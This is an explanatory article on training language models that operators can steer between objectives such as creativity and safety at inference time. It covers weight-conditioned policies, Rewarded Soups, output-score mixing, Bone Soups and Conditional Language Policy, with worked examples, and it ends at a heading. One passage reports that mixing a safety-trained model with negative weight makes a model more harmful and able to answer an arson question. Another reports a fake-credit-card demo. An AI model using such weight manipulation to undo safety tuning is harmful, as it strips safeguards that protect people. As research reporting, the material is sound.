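# Language models that can be steered between creativity and safety at inference time

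## Training one model for several rewards

A steerable language model is a single trained model whose behaviour depends on a setting that its operator supplies with the prompt. The setting specifies how much each of several objectives should count. For example, an operator might use one setting to get inventive, risky fiction and another to get cautious, inoffensive text, switching between them from one request to the next with no further training. Engineers call this steering at *inference time*, which is when a trained model produces text.

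The pairing of creativity with safety comes from the opening sentence of the abstract of *Conditioned Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024), which gives the two as examples of behaviour that training with rewards should produce. The paper's experiments don't measure either one. The models write summaries, and the rewards grade a summary's overlap with a reference summary, its faithfulness to the source and its general quality. Creativity and safety are a convenient illustration because it takes no technical knowledge to see how they might conflict, and the same mathematics applies to any objectives that someone can score.

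### From scores to behaviour

Researchers call a language model a *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The model's *parameters*, the learned numbers inside the network, determine those probabilities. Reward-based fine-tuning changes the parameters of a model that has already learned to write. In each round, the model answers a prompt, a scorer grades the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make highly graded answers more probable. The grade applies to the whole response, not to each word.

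The scorer is usually a second network, the *reward model*. In the standard recipe, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the chosen response the higher score. The wider the gap between the two scores, the more confidently it predicts the choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) covers this recipe at book length. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the template, used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning loop. A reward can also be a plain formula, such as the number of words a summary shares with a reference.

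REINFORCE, the simplest *policy-gradient* method, raises or lowers the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its score minus a baseline, typically an average. If four responses to one prompt score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the average is 4, so the update makes the response that scored 6 more probable and the one that scored 2 less probable. The two that scored 4 contribute nothing to the update.

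Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adds a check on how far training has moved the probability of each token (the word fragments in which models write). It divides the token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the response. Once this ratio has moved far enough in the desired direction, for instance above 1.2 for a token in a good response, PPO stops pushing it further. PPO also trains an extra network to predict the score to come, which gives each token its own baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't need the extra network, because it samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. Lambert points out that the three methods are closely related, and researchers have built steerable models on all of them.

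A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and long training against it turns up responses that score well for bad reasons. The usual protection is the *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the model's response probabilities away from those of the starting model. The full objective is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

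where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $R$ the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average, over the new policy's own responses, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old. A response that fine-tuning has made ten times as probable contributes about 2.3, multiplied by $\beta$. With a large $\beta$ the model stays close to where it started; with a small one it has more room to chase the score. Lambert notes that many developers now switch the penalty off when they train models on reasoning problems, where a program can check the answer. Creativity and safety have no such answer key, so for them the reason for the penalty stands.

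The objective has an exact solution. Under the best policy, the probability of each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by $\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, rearranges that solution to express the reward in terms of the best policy. The reward for a response equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of its probability under the best policy divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. DPO is far simpler to run than PPO, though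 Lambert judges that reinforcement learning keeps winning out over the simpler alternatives.

### One policy for every weight vector

The training described so far uses a single reward. With two or more, developers commonly multiply each reward by a number that represents its importance and add up the results. These numbers are non-negative and sum to one. Together they form a *weight vector*, and the total is the *weighted sum*. A developer who picks (0.5, 0.5) and trains on the weighted sum gets a *specialist*, a model for that one balance. Anyone who later wants (0.8, 0.2) has to train again.

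A *conditioned policy* takes the weight vector as an input. Its training objective, in the form that Wang and colleagues give it (with slightly different notation), averages the previous one over many weight vectors:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q,\;x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w)}\big[w_1R_1(x,y)+\dots+w_mR_m(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

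Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $Q$ for the distribution from which training draws its weight vectors. Each training step draws one vector, say 0.2 on creativity and 0.8 on safety. The model receives it, either as text in the prompt or through some change to the parameters, and writes a response. Every reward model scores the response, and the same weights combine the scores into one reward. A response that scores 1 on creativity and 5 on safety gets a reward of 4.2 under these weights, but only 1.8 if they are reversed. Because the reward for the same text depends on the weights, the model learns to adapt its responses to them.

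Gupta and colleagues (2025) adapt DPO in a similar way. In each sampled pair, they label the response with the higher weighted sum of rewards as preferred, so changing the weights can flip the label.

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a specialist for each of eleven weight vectors on harmlessness and helpfulness, starting from the seven-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2-7B. The eleven runs took 101.94 GPU hours in total. Their conditioned policy, which accepts any weight vector, took 8.95 GPU hours to train, slightly less than the average specialist.

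Maximizing the average over weight vectors does not necessarily maximize the result for each one. It would if a network could behave in a completely separate way for every weight vector, but real networks share their parameters across all of them. Training may therefore improve results at common weight vectors but worsen them at rare or difficult ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that in theory the ideal solution is a large set of policies, possibly growing exponentially with the number of objectives. They assume that one large language model is expressive enough to approximate the whole set, which only experiments can test.

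This approach predates language models and comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents that collect several rewards at once. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe a public transport system that must keep down both travel times and pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. Planners cannot recompute the whole timetable every morning, so they do better to prepare a set of policies in advance and choose among them once they know the day's price. Roijers and colleagues call this the "unknown weights" scenario, and a steerable language model is an instance of it.

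An alternative to preparing a set of policies is to train a single model that takes the reward weights as input. According to Lee and colleagues, reinforcement learning researchers were doing this by 2011 and had extended it to deep networks by 2019. A parallel line of work, loss-conditional training, applied the same idea outside reinforcement learning. Dosovitskiy and Djolonga's *You Only Train Once* (2020) gave a network the coefficients of its training loss as input, so that one image-compression model, for example, could serve many balances between file size and quality.

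Roijers and colleagues give a second reason for wanting many policies available, which is more relevant to creativity than the first. People find it hard to put a number on a hypothetical trade-off, but much easier to choose between actual alternatives. A novelist may not know whether safety should have a weight of 0.3 or 0.4, yet know at once which of five drafts is right.

### What a weighted sum selects

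Suppose that three policies are available, with these average scores:

| Policy | Creativity | Safety | Weighted sum at (0.2, 0.8) | at (0.5, 0.5) | at (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 5 | **4.2** | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Balanced | 3 | 4 | 3.8 | **3.5** | 3.2 |
| Bold | 5 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.0 | **4.2** |

The first weight is for creativity. Each policy wins once in the table, but the ranges of weights over which they win differ in width. The cautious policy wins for every creativity weight below one third, the balanced one from there to 0.6, and the bold one from 0.6 up. Raising the weight from 0.65 to 0.95 therefore doesn't change the policy. Lee and colleagues cite a 1997 result that evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced trade-offs.

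The effect of the weights also depends on the scales of the rewards. If the creativity scorer graded out of fifty instead of five, the bold policy would score highest even at weights of (0.2, 0.8), with 10.8 against 9.2 for the balanced policy and 6 for the cautious one. Some methods therefore rescale each reward before adding them.

One policy *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of the three policies dominates another, because the more creative ones are less safe. Together they form the *Pareto front*, the set of trade-offs in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

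If the balanced policy instead scored 2.5 on both creativity and safety, it would still be on the Pareto front, because it would be more creative than the cautious policy and safer than the bold one. Someone might well want this policy, but no choice of weights would select it. Its weighted sum would always be 2.5, while the higher of the other two policies' weighted sums is always at least 3.

*In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which trains weight-conditioned policies for robot control among other tasks, lists this well-known blind spot as a limitation of its method. Other rules for combining scores avoid it. The Tchebycheff rule, for instance, minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With (5, 5) as the ideal and equal weights, the cautious and bold policies each fall short by 4 on one objective, while the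 middle policy falls short by only 2.5 on each, so it wins. This rule makes training harder because it applies to average scores and cannot be split into a separate reward for each response.

A good defense of the weighted sum is that policies may randomize. Using the cautious policy for half of all requests and the bold one for the other half gives average scores of (3, 3), which is better on both rewards than (2.5, 2.5). Roijers and colleagues show that when random choice is allowed, mixing the policies that weighted sums select is always enough to build the entire Pareto front. According to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), the weighted sum itself can then reach every Pareto-optimal policy. Language models meet this condition because they already sample their responses at random.

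However, training may not settle on a mixed policy even when the weighted sum can reach it. At equal weights, the cautious policy, the bold policy and every mixture of them tie at 3, so training has no reason to prefer a mixture. At any other weights, one of the extremes scores highest. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) treats this as a central defect of weighted sums: in practice they recover only the corners of the front.

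For language models, the KL penalty reduces the problem, as the exact solution given earlier shows. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one scoring (1, 5) and the other (5, 1), equally probable under the starting model. With $\beta = 1$, the more creative response has a probability of 50 percent at equal weights, 69 percent when creativity has a weight of 0.6, and 92 percent at 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, its probability is already above 99.9 percent at 0.6, so a small change in the weights makes the model choose that response almost every time. A strong penalty makes control more gradual, but it does so by keeping the policy near its starting point, which may leave it short of the true front.

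Even smooth control of this kind only controls averages. If a model chooses at random between reckless and dull stories, a user who asks for one story will not get something in between. Roijers and colleagues raise the same worry about medicine, where randomizing a patient's treatment may be unethical even if the average outcome is good. Mean scores cannot distinguish a conditioned policy that writes moderately bold stories at (0.5, 0.5) from one that alternates between two extremes.

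### Coverage and control

Researchers mostly use *hypervolume* to compare whole sets of trade-offs. It is the area (or volume, with more than two objectives) of all the score combinations that a method's results dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. For the original three policies and a reference point of (0, 0), the area splits into three vertical strips. The cautious policy sets the height at 5 between creativity 0 and 1, for an area of 5. The balanced policy sets it at 4 between 1 and 3, for an area of 8. Only the bold policy remains between 3 and 5, at height 1, for an area of 2. The hypervolume is the sum of these areas, 15.

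Hypervolume depends heavily on the reference point. With the reference point at (1, 1), the same three policies have a hypervolume of 6, all of it from the balanced one. Lee and colleagues place the reference point just below the worst scores that any compared method reached, while other researchers use a fixed origin after rescaling, so hypervolumes from different papers can't be compared.

A more serious weakness is that hypervolume does not measure whether a model can be steered. A model that ignores the weight vector and always scores (4, 4) has a hypervolume of 16, which is higher than that of the three policies above.

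A separate measure, the *span*, can detect this. It is the difference between a method's highest and lowest mean score on one objective as the weight vector varies. The span is 4 on each objective for the three policies and 0 for the model stuck at (4, 4). Span alone would be just as misleading, since a model that offers only (0, 5) and (5, 0) has a span of 5 on both objectives but a hypervolume of zero. *Steerability* is broader than span because it also covers how consistently behaviour moves. One way to check consistency is to count reversals, where raising an objective's weight lowers its score.

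This is more than a theoretical worry, as an experiment by Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, makes plain. Their method gives each objective its own small trainable addition to a frozen model, and the weight vector sets the proportions in which the additions mix. For comparison they trained a version that saw only equal weights, then tested both versions at eleven settings on helpfulness and harmlessness:

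| Model | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no weight input | 0.685 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained at equal weights only | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Trained across weight vectors | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |

The version trained at equal weights achieved more than 70 percent of the full method's gain in hypervolume over the starting model, but less than a tenth of its span. Most of the hypervolume gain here came from general improvement on both objectives, which any competent fine-tuning might deliver. The ability to choose between the objectives is visible almost only in the last two columns.

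## Rewarded Soups: mixing separately trained models

The simplest way to make a steerable model is to train one specialist per reward, then blend the specialists when someone asks for a particular balance. This requires no training on weight vectors. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to reward-based fine-tuning in *Rewarded soups*, and their version is the baseline for most later methods. The name comes from "model soups", an earlier practice of averaging several fine-tuned copies of one model to get a better one.

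With two rewards, Rewarded Soups needs only two training runs, no matter how many different balances between the rewards people later ask for, whereas Lee and colleagues needed a separate run for each of their eleven weight vectors.

### Averaging parameters

All the specialists must start from the same model. Each then trains on its own reward, with no knowledge of the others. To serve a weight vector $w$, the operator averages their parameters in those proportions:

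$$\theta(w)=w_1\theta_1+\dots+w_m\theta_m$$

If a parameter is 0.30 in the creative specialist and 0.10 in the safe one, mixing them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.26. The blend is an ordinary model of the same size as each specialist, so it generates text at the same speed.

It is surprising that mixing models' parameters works, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the average of two good networks can be useless. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. The attention layers of a language model, which control how much each earlier token affects the next one, multiply the outputs of two matrices. Flipping the sign of both matrices leaves the product unchanged, so the model behaves the same. But in an equal average of the flipped model and the original, both matrices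 are zero.

*Linear mode connectivity* is the property that rules out such failures. Two networks have it if performance holds up along the whole straight line between their parameters. Rame and colleagues extend the definition to several rewards. For every choice of proportions $w$ and every reward $R_k$, they require

$$R_k\big(w_1\theta_1+\dots+w_m\theta_m\big)\;\ge\; w_1R_k(\theta_1)+\dots+w_mR_k(\theta_m)$$

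where $R_k(\theta)$ is the average score of the model with parameters $\theta$. If one specialist scores (5, 1) and the other (1, 5), their equal blend must score at least (3, 3). An operator could get the same averages by tossing a coin between the two specialists for each request, so this is a fairly modest requirement. The paper's second hypothesis asks for much more. It holds that the blends make up the Pareto front, so that no other model the same training procedure could produce would dominate them.

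We can expect connectivity because the models share a starting point. Fine-tuning moves a pre-trained model's parameters only a short distance, and over short distances a network's output changes roughly in proportion to the change in its parameters. Averaging the parameters of two fine-tuned models therefore gives roughly the average of their outputs. Networks trained from scratch end up too far apart for this to hold. Rame and colleagues' proof that soups are near-optimal covers only a simplified setting with quadratic rewards, so the case for the method depends on their experiments.

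For the language tasks, the researchers trained low-rank adapters for LLaMA-7B with PPO. In summarization, one reward model scored summaries for completeness and the other for factuality. The blends scored above the straight line between the two specialists, as the first hypothesis requires. To test the second, the researchers trained more specialists on fixed weighted sums of the rewards and measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. The soups needed only two training runs and roughly matched the whole series of extra specialists, with areas of 0.367 against 0.340 on news articles and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts.

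The other language tasks, which included answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as a helpful assistant, are weaker evidence about what happens when creativity and safety conflict. Their reward models differed in architecture and training procedure, but all scored whether an answer was adequate, and rewards that mostly agree leave little to trade off.

The rewards conflicted more sharply when a simulated humanoid learned to walk. One specialist was rewarded only for speed, while the other was also penalized for forceful movements. Blending the two gave a reasonable range between risky and cautious walking, although a specialist trained with half the penalty did slightly better. But in image generation, the soups beat specialists trained on weighted sums of the rewards. Mixing in 10 or 20 percent of a second specialist even raised the first specialist's score on its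 own reward.

The best proportions for a blend can differ from the weight vector, but in image captioning, Rame and colleagues found that using the weight vector directly came close to the best available blend. Where it doesn't, an operator can try several blends on sample prompts and keep the one with the highest weighted sum of rewards.

### Averaging output scores

Models can also be blended at their outputs. At each step, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, or *logit*, then exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) average these scores across models without changing the parameters. They mainly blend a fine-tuned model with its starting model, which changes the strength of the KL penalty after training. Shi and colleagues blend models that each specialize in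 one reward, a method they call *multi-objective decoding*.

This kind of averaging has a proper justification. The exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, from the previous section, gives the best specialist for reward $R_i$ as

$$\pi_i(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(R_i(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z_i(x)}$$

where $Z_i(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Now raise each specialist's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results:

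$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_iR_i(x,y)\Big)}{\prod_i Z_i(x)^{w_i}}$$

The starting model's probability appears only once on the right because the weights sum to one. The denominator is the same for every response, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, leaving the best policy for the weighted sum. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted average of log-probabilities, which is why averaging output scores is the right operation.

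In the earlier example, two responses score (1, 5) and (5, 1) and start out equally probable, with $\beta=1$. The creative specialist gives the bolder response a probability of 98.2 percent, and the safe specialist gives it 1.8 percent. Multiplying these probabilities with weights of (0.8, 0.2) yields 92 percent, the same as training directly on the weighted sum. Averaging them with the same weights would give 79 percent.

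The result requires every specialist to be optimal and to share the same starting model and $\beta$. It also applies to whole responses, but rescaling exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible response, so both methods work token by token instead. This is an approximation because they choose each token without accounting for how the blend will continue.

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by retraining summarization models at several penalty strengths and comparing them with blends meant to imitate them. A larger language model rated the two about equally good. On a second measure, the blends closely matched the retrained models at weak and moderate settings, but matched them less well when the blends went beyond the fine-tuned model to imitate penalties weaker than the one used to train it.

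They also gave a small demonstration of adjustable safety, using the chat model Zephyr-7B and a request for help making a fake credit card. Without the fine-tuned model in the blend, the reply listed steps. With the fine-tuned model alone, it warned against the idea. At ten times the fine-tuning effect, the reply still refused but was starting to become incoherent.

Blending the output scores of separate models requires one forward pass per specialist for every token. Two models take twice the time and memory of one, though storing the specialists as low-rank adapters saves much of the memory. Wang and colleagues timed parameter mixing against output blending with two models on 1,000 prompts and found that parameter mixing was about twice as fast.

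In return, the specialists only need to share a vocabulary, so they can differ in size. Shi and colleagues combined a seven-billion-parameter coding model with two thirteen-billion-parameter chat models, one of them tuned for safety. With weights of 0.75 for the coding model and 0.1 and 0.15 for the chat models, the mixture scored 45.1 on a coding test, while the coding model alone scored 41.7. A toxicity score also fell from 5 to 0.58. Nearly equal weights raised a reasoning score from about 49 to 55.7 but cut the coding score to 22, lower than any of the three models scored alone.

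The size of output mixing's advantage over soups is less clear. Shi and colleagues report that output mixing earned rewards 12.8 percent higher than a parameter soup when helpfulness, harmlessness and humour were weighted equally. However, it did worse than specialists trained on the weighted sum for the trade-off between harmlessness and humour. A later comparison, described below, found almost no difference in hypervolume between output mixing and soups.

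Output mixing also allows negative weights. Shi and colleagues trained one model on human judgments of which answers were better and another on judgments of which were safer. When they mixed the two models' outputs with weights of 5 and −4, the harmlessness score was −14.9, compared with −8.3 for the first model alone, and the mixture answered a question about arson. A parameter soup with the same weights only repeated one word. Anyone who can choose the weights could therefore use a safety-trained model to make another model more dangerous, without training an unsafe one.

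### When the specialists do not overlap

Real specialists are never exactly optimal. Wang and colleagues therefore work out how much output mixing can lose when each of two specialists falls short of its best possible penalized score by at most $\varepsilon$. With weight $\lambda$ on the second reward and $1-\lambda$ on the first, the loss is at most of the order of

$$\Big((1-\lambda)\,C_{21}^{\,\lambda}+\lambda\,C_{12}^{\,1-\lambda}+p_{\min}^{-2}\Big)\,\varepsilon$$

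$C_{21}$ is the largest value of $\pi_2(y\mid x)/\pi_1(y\mid x)$ over all prompts and responses, and $C_{12}$ is the largest value of the inverse ratio. Both are small when the specialists give similar probabilities to the same responses. If one specialist gives almost no probability to a response that is likely under the other, $C_{21}$ or $C_{12}$ becomes very large. With equal weights, the first two terms add up to 2 if both maximum ratios are 4, and to 100 if both are 10,000. The last term depends on $p_{\min}$, the smallest probability that either specialist gives to any response that matters.

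The bound's numerical value is of little use for language. A hundred-token response in which every token has a probability of one half has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so the last term alone makes the guarantee meaningless. (An appendix to the paper gives this term a different form, which has the same problem.) The bound is more useful as a qualitative warning that small errors in the specialists can harm the mixture more when their outputs overlap less. The exact result for perfect specialists does not extend to parameter averaging. Shi and colleagues prove that, under the usual KL penalty, it may be impossible to obtain the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards by blending the specialists' parameters.

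Wang and colleagues add a counterexample, with one prompt, three possible answers and no KL penalty:

| Answer | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Weighted sum at (0.5, 0.5) | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.75** | 0% | 0% |

The third answer is a good compromise, with the highest weighted sum whenever both weights lie between 0.25 and 0.75. Neither specialist ever gives it, because another answer scores higher on its own reward. Averaging their probabilities produces only the first two answers, for an average score of 0.5. Multiplying their probabilities gives zero for all three answers. When Wang and colleagues ran the example, a parameter soup also failed to learn the third answer, but a policy trained on intermediate weight vectors found it. For a writer, the third answer might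 be a story that is both daring and harmless. Training a model for only one of those qualities would not favor such a story.

This does not contradict the proof that output mixing is exact, because the proof relies on a KL penalty, which keeps every answer's probability above zero. Suppose the three answers are equally likely under the starting model and $\beta=0.1$. The best specialist for reward 1 then gives the third answer a probability of 7.6 percent, and by symmetry so does the other specialist. Each gives the other's top answer only 0.004 percent. Multiplying the two specialists' outputs at equal weights gives the third answer 86 percent, the correct probability for equally weighted rewards. Mixing can therefore make a behaviour common even if neither specialist favours it, provided that both give it some probability.

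But that small probability has to be accurate. Suppose training lowers it from 7.6 to 0.01 percent in both specialists, with the difference going to each one's most likely answer. Each specialist loses less than one percent of its best possible score, so a developer checking it alone would hardly notice. In the mixture, the third answer's probability falls from 86 percent to under 1 percent, and the mixture's loss is more than twenty times that of either specialist. Reward-based training makes such errors likely because it corrects a model only on the responses the model samples.

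### Specialists trained on blended rewards

One remedy is to make the specialists less extreme. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, train each one mostly on its own reward but partly on the others. With two rewards and a main share of 0.6, one specialist maximizes $0.6R_1+0.4R_2$ and the other $0.4R_1+0.6R_2$. The proportions for mixing their parameters must then allow for the blending. If $s$ is the main share and $w_1$ the weight on the first reward, the first specialist's proportion is

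$$\lambda_1=\frac{w_1-(1-s)}{2s-1}$$

and the second's is $1-\lambda_1$. A request for weights of (0.6, 0.4) gets the first specialist unchanged, which is right, since it trained on exactly that weighted sum.

They illustrate the benefit with a toy model that has only two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and these rewards:

$$R_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad R_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

The ordinary specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so their equal blend is (2, 0), which has a weighted sum of −3.5. The optimum is (2, −0.6), which scores −2.6. Specialists trained with a main share of 0.6 blend to about (2, −0.58), which is almost as good. Part of the ordinary soup's shortfall comes from using the weight vector as the mixing proportions. With 71 percent of the second specialist instead of half, it would score −2.86.

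In exchange, Bone Soups does worse at the extremes. If someone wants only the first reward, the weight vector is (1, 0) and the formula gives proportions of 3 and −2. These put the blend well beyond both specialists, in a region where neither has trained. In the toy model it lands at about (1, 0.06) and scores −0.87 on the first reward, whereas an ordinary soup would return the first specialist and score a perfect 0. Raising the main share to 0.8 gives milder proportions of 1.33 and −0.33, but makes the specialists more like those in an ordinary soup.

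The three-answer problem shows the tradeoff in this choice. With a main share of 0.8 and no KL penalty, each specialist still gives its own answer, which scores 0.8 against 0.75 for the compromise, so mixing the specialists cannot produce the compromise. With a share of 0.7, both specialists switch to the third answer. Equal weights now give the right result, but every other setting gives the same answer, because the two specialists behave identically. The front has collapsed to a single point, and no mixture of their outputs can bring back the first or second answer. Xie and colleagues warn of a milder version of this effect, where a small main share leaves only minor differences between the specialists and so weakens control.

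In practice they tried shares of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, trained each for a fifth of the planned steps and kept the one with the largest hypervolume. Their experiments with LLaMA-2-7B gave these hypervolumes:

| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Faithful and preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter soup | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
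| Bone Soups | **1.24** | **1.24** | **1.12** |

All three methods kept all eleven tested weight vectors on the front in these tasks. In a question-answering task with a smaller model, Bone Soups again had larger hypervolumes than ordinary soups, but the gains were modest, for example from 0.17 to 0.20 for factuality against completeness. For that pair, nine of its eleven settings stayed on the front, compared with ten for the ordinary soup.

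The blended rewards may not account for all of the gains. Xie and colleagues also move the finished mixture further from the starting model, by up to half the distance that fine-tuning had already moved it. This can raise several rewards at once, much as a weaker KL penalty would. Some of the improvement may also come from better exploitation of the scorers, since reward models and GPT-4 did all the grading.

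## Conditional Language Policy: training the mixture itself

Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups train their specialists separately and mix them only at the end, so they never train the mixtures that people use. *Conditional Language Policy* (first titled *Conditioned Language Policy*), a 2024 Google paper by Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, trains the mixtures themselves. Like the soups, its method, CLP, keeps one copy of the chosen parameters for each reward, but it trains all the copies together, on responses that their mixtures generate.

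### One training step

CLP begins by copying the starting model's parameters, or some of them, once for each reward. At this point all the copies are identical. Each training step then has five parts:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, a weight vector $w$ and a KL strength $\alpha$.
2. Average the copies in the proportions $w$, which gives one ordinary model.
3. Have that model answer the prompts.
4. Score each answer on every reward and combine the scores using the same $w$.
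5. Adjust the copies to make highly scored answers more probable.

The combined score for a response is

$$r=(1-\alpha)\big(w_1R_1(x,y)+\dots+w_mR_m(x,y)\big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. It does the same job as the $\beta$ of the earlier sections, and the two are related by $\beta=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Suppose a response scores 0.8 on the first reward and 0.4 on the second, with weights of (0.25, 0.75). The weighted sum is 0.5. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the KL term is 10, the response gets 0.495 minus 0.10, or 0.395.

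The mixing works the same way for every copied parameter. If a parameter is 2.0 in the first copy and 4.0 in the second, the same weights give 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.75 × 4.0 = 3.5. The model writes its response with the value 3.5, and the training algorithm works out how that value should change. By the chain rule, each copy receives this gradient multiplied by its own weight. An update that would raise the mixed value by 0.1 therefore raises the first copy by 0.025 and the second by 0.075. A copy with a weight of zero doesn't change at all. (These figures assume plain gradient steps. Wang and colleagues used an optimizer called Adafactor, which also rescales the updates.)

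In this example, the first copy takes a quarter of an update that mostly serves the second reward. Over many steps, each copy adapts to being mixed as well as to its own reward, so the copies don't become specialists. CLP can therefore find the compromise that neither specialist would give in the previous section's three-answer example.

The gradient rule also explains why the model becomes steerable. With two rewards, one step changes the gap between the copies in proportion to $w_1-w_2$. A step at (0.5, 0.5) moves both copies equally, whereas a step at (0.9, 0.1) changes the gap by 0.8 times the gradient. Since the copies start identical, training only at equal weights would keep them identical, and the weight vector would have no effect. This fits the experiment by Karouzos and Aletras described earlier, in which a version trained only at equal weights barely responded to the weight vector.

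Any policy-gradient method can carry out the last part of the step, and Wang and colleagues chose REINFORCE. A second network predicts each reward separately, and the weight vector combines these predictions into a baseline the same way it combines the scores. They drew one weight vector per batch of 32 prompts, because a new vector for each prompt would have required averaging the copies 32 times.

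As with a soup, the operator averages the copies once for each setting, which adds little overhead when many requests share that setting. If every user chose a different setting, the service would need a separate set of averaged parameters for each one.

### Making the KL strength adjustable

The strength of the KL penalty can also be a setting. The operator then mixes some of the starting model back in:

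$$\theta(\alpha,w)=(1-k)\big(w_1\theta_1+\dots+w_m\theta_m\big)+k\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}},\qquad k=\frac{\alpha-\alpha_{\min}}{\alpha\,(1-\alpha_{\min})}$$

Here $\alpha_{\min}$ is the weakest penalty used in training and $k$ is the starting model's share. The share is 0 at $\alpha=\alpha_{\min}$ and 1 at $\alpha=1$, where only the penalty counts and the starting model minimizes it because its KL from itself is zero.

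The share rises quickly in between. With $\alpha_{\min}=0.01$, it is 50.5 percent at $\alpha=0.02$ and 90.9 percent at $\alpha=0.1$. If the parameter in the example started at 3.0, its mixed value of 3.5 would fall to about 3.25 at $\alpha=0.02$.

The formula comes from the exact solution given earlier, which multiplies the reward by $1/\beta$, or $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. That multiplier is 99 at $\alpha=0.01$ and 9 at $\alpha=0.1$. The stronger penalty should therefore keep 9/99, or about 9 percent, of the effect of fine-tuning, with the rest coming from the starting model.

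This reasoning is exact only for averaging the output scores of optimal models. Wang and colleagues apply it to averaging parameters, where it is approximate, but it worked better than the simplest alternative, setting $k=\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.1$, that alternative would keep 90 percent of the fine-tuning instead of 9 percent.

They also draw $\alpha$ so that every value of $k$ is equally likely. Half of the draws then fall below 0.02. The model learns little from strong penalties, since these only pull it back to where it started.

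The test of this setting used a single fixed reward, weighted 90 percent on factual support and 10 percent on overlap with a reference summary. The overlap term was meant to discourage the model from exploiting the factuality scorer. After 10,000 steps, CLP moved smoothly between the starting model and the fully tuned one as $\alpha$ varied, as long as it had copied more than the final layer. It was competitive with decoding-time realignment, the slower output-blending method of the previous section.

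### Which parameters to copy

Copying every parameter gives the most freedom but takes the most memory. Wang and colleagues compared three versions. The table gives their sizes for two rewards and a 770-million-parameter model from T5, a family of Google models that turn one text into another.

| Version | Copied for each reward | Parameters stored | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything | 1,540 million | Best |
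| Attention | Attention parameters in the first 12 of 24 layers | About 920 million | Nearly as good |
| Final layer | The layer that scores the next token | 770 million plus one extra layer | Often poor |

CLP stores one copy of the chosen parameters per reward and a single copy of everything else. The attention parameters in the table make up about a fifth of the model. With three rewards, the full version takes three times the memory of one model, and the attention version takes 1.4 times.

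The final layer turns the model's internal representation of the text into scores for the next token. If only this layer is copied, the weight vector can change the choice of words but can't affect earlier processing. Attention layers control how the model combines information from different parts of the text, so changing them can alter which parts a summary uses. Wang and colleagues stress that the location of the copied parameters matters as well as their number.

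### Experiments on summaries

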